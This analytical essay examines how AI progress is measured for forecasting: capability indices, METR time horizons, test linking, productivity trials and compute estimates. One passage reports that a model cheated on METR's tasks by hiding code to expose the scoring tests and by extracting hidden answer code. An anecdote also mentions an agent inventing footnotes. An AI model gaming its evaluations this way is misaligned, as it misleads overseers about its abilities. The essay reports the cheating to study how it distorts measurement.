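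The number of tests also matters, because the method counts each benchmark's average score separately. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Using results on individual questions would avoid this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses such results and keeps each question's difficulty fixed across half-year periods, so that the questions link the periods. However, only averages are available for many benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues preferred to cover more benchmarks.

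### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI continues to apply the method to new data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which by mid-2026 drew on its collection of 41 benchmarks. The index uses different units from the original paper. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. Epoch AI has put GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. By this measure, the step from GPT-5 to Astra was nearly as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

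An ECI value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also converts it into the score that a model with that value should get on each benchmark. A model's actual scores can differ widely between benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, has an ECI of about 142, and Epoch AI reports that it scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath.

An ECI value is specific to one edition of the index. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had added seven benchmarks to the index. Each time benchmarks are added, all the values are refitted, so an old model's value can change even though nobody has retested it. Epoch AI plans to keep the two reference models at 130 and 150, but the other models' values can still change. A forecaster should take the whole series from one edition rather than copy each model's value from the month of its release.

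Two indices can share a method and a name but use different scales. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program for its own use and added internal tests. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to the same page, the two indices' values are not directly comparable because few results connect Anthropic's internal tests with the public ones.

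### Difficulty measured in human time

METR's time horizon measures each task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. This measure doesn't depend on AI results, so the method doesn't need models that took several tests.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

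To time the tasks, researchers hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

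Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

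METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A fivefold difference corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, about 36% on two-hour tasks and 12% on ten-hour tasks.

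A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

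From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, six years later, had one of 110 minutes. That is nearly 12 doublings, and on this scale each counts as the same amount of progress, whether from two seconds to four or from one hour to two. Nobody has shown that the last doubling was as large an improvement in ability as the first. But a doubling at least means that the model now succeeds half the time on tasks in the suite that take people twice as long, whereas a gain of one ECI point has no such interpretation.

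### Whose hour, and which tasks

The length of a task in human time depends on who does it. On tasks that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own software projects, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be between 3 and 12 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

If two ways of timing tasks always differed by the same factor, a forecaster could mostly ignore the difference, because every time horizon would change by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. But Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that test, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suggest one possible reason is that the estimates were too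 low for the easier tasks in particular. Such an error would shorten the horizons of weaker models most, which would make the doubling time look shorter than it was.

Tasks that take people the same time can also differ widely in difficulty for AI. METR (2026) ran into this in January, when it released a new version of its suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could easily cheat on. Human time was supposed to make the old and new versions comparable, but the horizons changed unevenly (in minutes):

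| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on METR's old task suite, and 59 times as long on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its harness, but concluded that this explained relatively little of the difference. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties, and considered the new suite an improvement.

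METR could not say how the new suite would have changed the trend since 2019, because it had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When it combined their old values with the new ones, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. That series mixes results from two versions of the test, which a common scale is meant to make comparable.

Kwa and colleagues had expected some of this trouble. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy or hard, all models' horizons rise or fall together, so they trusted the trend more than any single value. But in a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

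### Where the time horizon runs out

Human time has no upper limit as a scale, but any suite of tasks can measure only up to a certain length. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

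Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them takes many hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so timing three people on each of five month-long tasks would take 2,505 hours, even if everyone succeeded on the first try. That is almost as long as all the human attempts in the original study took together.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness in June 2026. On METR's tasks, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the evaluators treat these attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

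| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The lowest and highest values differ by a factor of about 24, or more than four and a half doublings. At the 89-day doubling time METR had measured since 2024, a decision about scoring would move the model more than a year along the trend. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

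METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but a forecaster can't use a measurement that relies on the trend to test whether the trend is continuing.

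### Do the links hold?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested two links between tests directly. The idea is to take models with results on both an old and a new test and fit a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

The function g is a transformation such as a logarithm, and this β is the slope of the line, not the β in METR's curve. If the slope is 1, the new test only shifts every result by the same amount, and a forecaster can join the two series after correcting for the shift. With any other slope, the new test also stretches or compresses the differences between models.

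For the two versions of METR's suite, Costa used the logarithm of the horizon and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Ten doublings on the old version would correspond to about 12 on the new one. The result rests on seven models, but leaving out any one of them still gave a slope between 1.13 and 1.28. (The seven pairs of values that METR published in January give about 1.26. Costa's data are from August, after METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which may explain the difference.)

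Costa's other link is between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more demanding questions and different answer options. Six models had taken both, and the slope depended on the formula:

| Transformation of the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| None (plain percentages) | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

The logit transformation undoes the S-shaped curve, and the probit is a similar transformation based on the normal distribution. With either one, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder MMLU, but with plain percentages it seems to spread the models about a third further apart than MMLU does. This is expected if the S-curve is right, because most of these models are nearer the top of MMLU, where the same improvement adds fewer points.

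This slightly favours Ho and colleagues' method, which uses the S-curve, but the evidence is weak. With six models, the slope on the logit scale could be between 0.79 and 1.16. Costa calculates that either comparison could reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 shared models. A 10% error in the slope would turn a 20-year forecast into one of 18 or 22 years.

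Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and the lines were fitted as if the old scores were exact, though they contain random error. Such error tends to pull a slope towards zero, so the real stretch between METR's two versions may be somewhat larger than 1.206. Whatever the exact figures, anyone who revises a test should run a planned set of models, spanning the full range of ability, on both versions.

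### How much of the complaint remains

The two scales resolve the most basic part of the complaint. Forecasters can now compare GPT-2 with a 2025 model, or a model tested only on old benchmarks with one tested only on new ones. The ECI makes these comparisons across a wide range of tests with little effort, and the time horizon makes them in a unit that people understand, though mostly for software.

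Equal steps on the ECI or an IQ scale are not necessarily equal improvements in ability. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares the two. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 100 to 115 are the same size on an IQ scale because its designers built it that way, but they need not add the same amount of intelligence. The sizes of the ECI's steps likewise depend on assuming an S-shaped curve. With another curve, the same scores would produce somewhat different distances, and so a different speed of progress.

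The time horizon avoids part of this problem because it is measured in hours, a unit that doesn't depend on the test results. But each horizon is specific to the kind of work tested. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Faults in the underlying tests also affect both scales. Wrong answer keys and points gained by guessing make the real curves differ from the ideal one that Ho and colleagues fit. Many of their scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Where a model had several results on one benchmark, they took the highest, which favours models that people tested more often.

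Combining tests reduces the effect of some of these faults. The models in the stitched data have about seven scores each, so if all counted equally, a leak that inflated one score would have about a seventh of its usual effect. The time horizon is more exposed, because few of its tasks are long enough to inform the estimates for the best models. It also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's current programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, and many of them come from the same tasks, so they aren't independent checks on one another.

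Combining tests doesn't correct a fault that most of them share. If developers train their models on exam questions and coding tasks in general, scores will rise on many tests at once, and the stitching formula will count that as a rise in capability. Both scales show faster progress from 2024, about 1.95 times as fast on the stitched scale and 1.75 times as fast on METR's. This agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration is an accident of either method, but it doesn't show how much of it came from training models for the kinds of task in the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such training had become common around the end of 2023.

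## The weak link between scores and economic impact

Even a perfect common scale would only measure performance on tests, and most forecasters care about jobs, output or the speed of research. A score can fail to predict these outcomes for three reasons. It may not reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model with that ability may not save anyone time at work. And people who get more work done may not create more products, revenue or growth.

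Large losses at these three steps matter less to a forecaster than unstable ones. If half of every gain disappeared at each step, an eighth would always get through, and a forecaster could measure that fraction once and keep using it. The forecast becomes unreliable if the fraction changes, for instance because AI begins to help with the step that had been holding up the others.

### Does the test measure the ability?

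A benchmark is valid if differences in score reflect differences in the ability it is meant to measure. In 2021, Raji and colleagues questioned whether popular benchmarks meet this standard. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) cites their paper and a later one for the argument that testing a model on its own can misrepresent how it performs in real work.

One cause is that researchers choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that a benchmark has to run quickly and often, which favours clean tasks with a definite end. OpenAI tried to get closer to real work with GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of tasks from many US occupations. Hundreds of experts helped build it, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, but the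 economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI concluded that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator of automation.

That conclusion is somewhat premature. The models had reached parity only months earlier, and a leading indicator is supposed to move before the economy does. GDPval might measure the quality of finished assignments well even if firms are slow to change how they work. We can't tell from the lack of economic change alone whether the test is flawed or AI adoption is slow.

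The essay's author also gave AI agents three tasks from work, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data, but after two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, the author still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into newsletter software but made up the footnotes.

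These are one person's judgements of three tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved, so they are more useful as examples of what a clean test leaves out. The economic model looked finished until someone compared its output with the original's. The article required knowledge of the newsletter's style, and the copying job required many small steps on a screen, any of which could go wrong.

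Epoch AI reports that on tasks done through a screen, models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that rate, a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, amounts to a delay of about three years. A forecaster could therefore keep using the headline trend and add three years for these tasks, as long as the two rates stayed equal.

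### Does the ability save anyone time?

Someone who hands a task to a model has to explain it, check the result and redo the work if it is wrong. Write T for the time the person would need alone, p for the model's chance of success, and b and c for the time spent on briefing and checking. If a failure means starting again, the model saves time only when

p × T > b + c

Suppose a person spends five minutes briefing a model on a task that would take the person an hour, and the model succeeds half the time. If checking the result takes 15 minutes, and the person redoes the task when the model fails, the expected total is 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes, which saves ten minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes, the expected total is 65 minutes, so the person would have been faster alone, even though the model's score is the same.

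*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI saved time on real work. The 16 developers in the study had an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they were working on. They listed 246 real bug reports and feature requests, which took two hours on average. Nearly all of these tasks were assigned at random, with equal odds, to either allow or forbid AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, splitting the work into smaller pieces when using AI could not inflate the result. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

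| | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The study had 16 developers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting, and that the result does not mean AI is useless in other jobs.

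Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, but the task times came from people new to the code. In this trial, AI had to improve on the much faster work of developers who knew their projects well. AI had looked far better on artificial tasks. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, it made developers 56% faster at building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled much of the model's training data.

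A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (95% confidence interval: 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

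Trials of this kind also become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it. A forecaster therefore can't count on a long series of such trials to replace benchmark scores.

Asking people how much faster they are is easier than measuring it, but the developers in the first trial believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses surveys of Anthropic's staff in which the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. It thinks the staff probably overestimate, but argues that a constant bias could not explain the rise. That argument is reasonable, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. A fourfold speed-up would cut completion times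 by 75%, while METR measured a cut of 18% for its returning developers.

Measuring speed can also overstate AI's value. Someone who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a day only if the chart was worth a day's work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value AI helped them create, instead of how long the same tasks would have taken without it.

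### Does more work become more output?

Software projects leave a public record of each stage of production, which makes them a good place to see where gains disappear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers save related changes as a commit, then open a pull request to ask others to review the changes and merge them into the project. A release is a version packaged for users.

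The study is not a randomised trial. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. Developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
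| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

(The sums use unrounded figures.)

The study's headline figures are that AI raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. The 180% is the sum of separate estimates for commits, from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and agents in 2025. The 30% excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Excluding those agents from the commit figure as well lowers it to 145%, which is still far above 30%.

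People might adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software. Even if timing caused that entire rise, it would explain only a fraction of the 109% increase for agents working alongside developers.

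The estimate for releases is weaker. It covers only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 who took up Claude Code. Releases rose by 29% for that group and by about 1% or less for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's tools. The count also doesn't measure how much each release contains, so it would not change if a team that publishes once a month put twice as many new features in each release.

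Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model of production in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results and found that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the standard formula for such a process, with both inputs set at 1 before AI, this gives

output = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

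where x is what arrives from the previous stage and h is human effort. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. If h stays at 1, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 9.1% more releases, against a measured 10.2%. If developers could have an unlimited amount of code for nothing, the same calculation would give 9.5%. Once reviewers and testers are the constraint, better code-writing adds almost nothing to releases.

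The model is deliberately simple, and fitting two parameters to five data points is a weak test of it. It also fits the data on agents poorly. It underpredicts the effects of agents that work alongside developers on files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. For agents that work alone, its prediction for commits is close, but it greatly underpredicts the rise in pull requests. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents help with later stages too, and expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

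So far the ratio has moved the other way. With autocomplete, releases rose by 28% as much as commits did. At that ratio, agents that work alongside developers would have raised releases by 31%, but the measured rise was 20%. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference may be due to chance. Even so, forecasters have no reason to treat the ratio as fixed, because the stages that the tools affect keep changing.

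More releases don't guarantee more users either. Demirer and colleagues tracked four software marketplaces and found a sharp rise in new applications on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where some of the gains may be.

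Firms can remove some of these bottlenecks by reorganising. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that the findings reflect ways of working designed before AI, and suggests that firms use smaller teams and put more people on the final stages. Tests of a model don't measure when firms will do this, because that depends on management.

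### Does training compute predict usefulness better?

Forecasters who prefer compute still have to show that more of it makes a model more useful, though they could argue that compute avoids the question of validity because it doesn't claim to measure an ability. Merali tested this link directly in two experiments. In both, professionals worked either without AI or with one of 13 models that differed in training compute. Experts in the same kind of work then graded the results out of seven.

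| | Translators (2024) | Consultants, data analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | more than 500 |
| Average task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time per task, for ten times the compute | 12.3% less (p = 0.001) | about 6% less (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade, for ten times the compute | 0.25 points higher | no detectable change |

The translation experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) supports compute as a measure of AI progress, because translators worked faster and better with models trained using more compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, the half of translators who were slower on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time, and the faster half saved 4.9%. If the average saving held over a thousandfold increase, a translation would take about a third less time.

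The 2025 experiment covers more kinds of work, but its evidence on compute is weak. If compute had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about three times in ten (p = 0.31). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 16% less time to 6% more for each tenfold increase in compute.

Merali nevertheless divides progress between compute and algorithms. Task time fell by about 8.3% for each year later that a model was released. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, which by the estimate above would account for 4.8 percentage points of that decline, leaving 3.5 for algorithmic progress. Compute's share of the gains is 56% in the abstract and 58% in the discussion. Dividing 4.8 by 8.3 gives 58%.

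This split has two problems besides the uncertainty about compute. First, the estimates come from different groups of people. The 316 people in the compute calculation all had AI, but the yearly figure comes from about 470 people, including those who worked without it. Merali entered those people as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the apparent yearly progress may be the benefit of having any AI at all. Second, the compute calculation doesn't hold the release date constant, so if the larger models were also newer, some of the algorithmic progress would count as compute. Given the confidence interval above, the share due to compute could be anything from less than zero to more than 100%.

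On analysis and writing tasks, the quality of the models' own answers rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. Those with the best models therefore handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone, even though a grade of five or more doubled their pay. Merali suggests that people can improve only on answers slightly better than their own.

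Neither compute nor a test of the model alone would have predicted that flat line. It might not last, because a firm that stopped asking staff to rework the model's answers could get the higher quality at once. (The participants used a text chat with few tools, and the tasks were short, so the result may not apply to agents on long projects.)

Merali's regressions relate time and quality to compute or to the model's release date, not to benchmark scores. They can show whether compute predicts usefulness, but not whether it predicts usefulness better than benchmark scores would.

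### Revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best evidence that scores do track economic value comes from sales. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. As a formula:

revenue = R₀ × 10^((ECI − E₀) / 15)

R₀ and E₀ are the revenue and the index value at some starting date. One extra index point goes with about 17% more revenue. Revenue is a demanding test because customers pay for AI only if they expect it to be worth the price. This relationship is hard to reconcile with the claim that scores have nothing to do with economic impact.

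It is much less clear that the scores themselves predict revenue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the ECI is currently growing by 15 points a year. At that rate, tenfold revenue growth per 15 points is the same as tenfold growth per year, so anything else that rises steadily would fit revenue equally well. Periods when the ECI grew at a different rate would be a better test. Epoch AI found that it grew more slowly before April 2024, so if the ECI drives revenue, revenue should have grown more slowly then too.

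The comparison also doesn't favour benchmarks over compute. In the group's model, the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The same revenue curve can therefore be expressed in terms of either the ECI or effective compute.

The AI Futures Project lists other causes of revenue growth that the formula leaves out, including a company's margins and the share of its computing power it uses to serve customers. It also warns that the true curve may not be exponential. Its forecasters expect growth to slow, with a median forecast of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. With the ECI still gaining 15 points a year, this forecast already departs from the fitted formula.

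The formula must eventually fail, because under it a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would reach $50 trillion after another 45 points, more than the annual output of the United States. Revenue also measures what customers pay one developer, not what they gain. Some of what they pay replaces spending on other software, and some funds experiments that never change how a firm works.

### What an economic forecast needs besides scores

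To get from time saved on tasks to growth, Merali uses a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by labour's share of costs and by the average saving on each task:

0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 20%

The result is a forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. But this forecast treats 1.751 as a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, when it is actually a 175% rise in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each task, so the saving should be 0.64. With that correction, the forecast falls to about 7%.

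The 175% figure combines an 81% gain in earnings per minute from having AI with five years of 8% annual progress. Average time per task fell by 143 seconds out of nearly 27 minutes, much less than one would expect from the 81% gain, and the fall was not statistically significant. Earnings per minute can rise a great deal if a few people finish very quickly. The largest uncertainties in this forecast are all about how people work with AI, and measuring the models more accurately would not reduce them.

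A narrower economic forecast is easier to defend. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used to base this forecast on METR's time horizon, but nobody could say how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up engineers at these companies. One of its forecasters puts the current speed-up at 2 times, assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expects the milestone when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

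The same calculation gives 33 months if the current speed-up is only 1.2 times, the top of the range that the group takes from METR's trial, and 44 months if it is 1.04 times, the bottom of the range. A very large disagreement about how useful AI is today moves the date by two years. The doubling time matters more when the current speed-up is lower, and the estimate of that time relies heavily on the staff surveys.

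Benchmark scores can support forecasts of economic impact a few years ahead if the work resembles the test and someone has recently measured how much of a gain in score carries over to that work. Coding comes closest to meeting these conditions. Forecasting employment or growth across the economy over decades would also require predicting which human tasks will remain bottlenecks and how quickly firms will reorganise around them. Neither benchmark scores nor training compute provides that information.

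## The case for compute, premise by premise

The case for compute has to rest on advantages other than predicting economic change. Written out as an argument, it has six premises:

1. Researchers can count the compute that went into a model.
2. The count has no ceiling or floor that models will soon reach.
3. A FLOP is the same unit for every task and in every decade.
4. Leaked test questions can't inflate the count.
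5. More compute predictably makes models more capable.
6. Companies' spending plans reveal future compute in advance.

If all six premises hold, forecasters can use compute to measure AI progress over decades and project it further. The argument depends most on the fifth, since compute is only an input to progress.

### Counting compute when developers disclose little

In 2018, OpenAI aimed to get each figure right to within a factor of two or three. That was realistic because most of the papers described the network in enough detail to count its operations. OpenAI's analysts also confirmed most of their figures with the people who wrote the papers.

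Developers of the best models now disclose much less. OpenAI's EU summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data gives the amount of text only as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI chose the last, which has no upper limit, so readers can't use it to estimate training compute with the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

The hardware gives a little more information about Astra's training compute. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics chips. If the run lasted between one and nine months, the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their peak speed, and the choice of number format could double that peak, the largest estimate would be about 30 times the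 smallest (9 × 1.67 × 2).

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, grades each estimate of training compute by how far off it might be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. The top of a speculative estimate's range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so that range covers more than four years of growth.

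Errors of that size have a limited effect on a trend that spans 60 years and many orders of magnitude. They matter much more for working out how capability depends on compute in recent models, many of which have no compute estimate at all.

Costa ran into this problem while trying to build a forecast of AI milestones, and audited the public data instead. The audit froze the record on 12 August 2026 and covered 62 systems, of which 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them. Costa picked systems that the planned forecast needed or that were important in their time. The sample is therefore not a census, and its percentages don't describe AI models in general. The compute figures came from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, with developers' own reports where appropriate. Costa then checked which systems had both a compute figure and a METR time horizon:

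| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 7 | 36 |
| No compute estimate | 19 | 0 |

All 35 open systems in the sample had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed system released in 2026. METR's time horizons covered only closed systems. That leaves seven systems for relating time horizons to compute, all released close together.

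Companies decide which compute figures to disclose, so the missing ones aren't missing at random. A line fitted to the models with known compute mostly describes open models and older closed ones. Costa notes that developers may have much fuller private records, but independent forecasters can't use them.

Epoch AI's later publications don't seem to close the gap. In July 2026, it still listed the largest known training run as that of Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its newest work on scale, listed up to November in *AI scaling*, is mostly about chip sales, data centres and companies' total spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity for research, training and everyday use combined. Forecasters can now follow a company's total compute better than the compute used to train its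 best model.

### How far compute can grow

The compute scale has no upper limit. OpenAI's series runs from the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959, to AlphaGo Zero without reaching a limit in either direction. There are, however, limits on how much compute anyone can buy. If they slow growth, the measure will correctly show the slowdown, whereas a saturated benchmark wouldn't register further progress. But a forecast that extrapolated the earlier growth would be wrong.

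OpenAI expected cost and the physics of chips to slow the trend eventually. It thought absolute limits were far away, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware and the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars.

Four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out when money would run out. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, they took OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and priced the largest run on the trend line at Google's cloud rates:

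| Cost of the largest run | Comparable to | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| over $450 million | | end of 2021 |
| $3.5 billion | building the National Ignition Facility | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| about $450 billion | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | October 2024 |
| more than US GDP | | June 2026 |

Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also expected chip shortages and trouble coordinating many processors on one model. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

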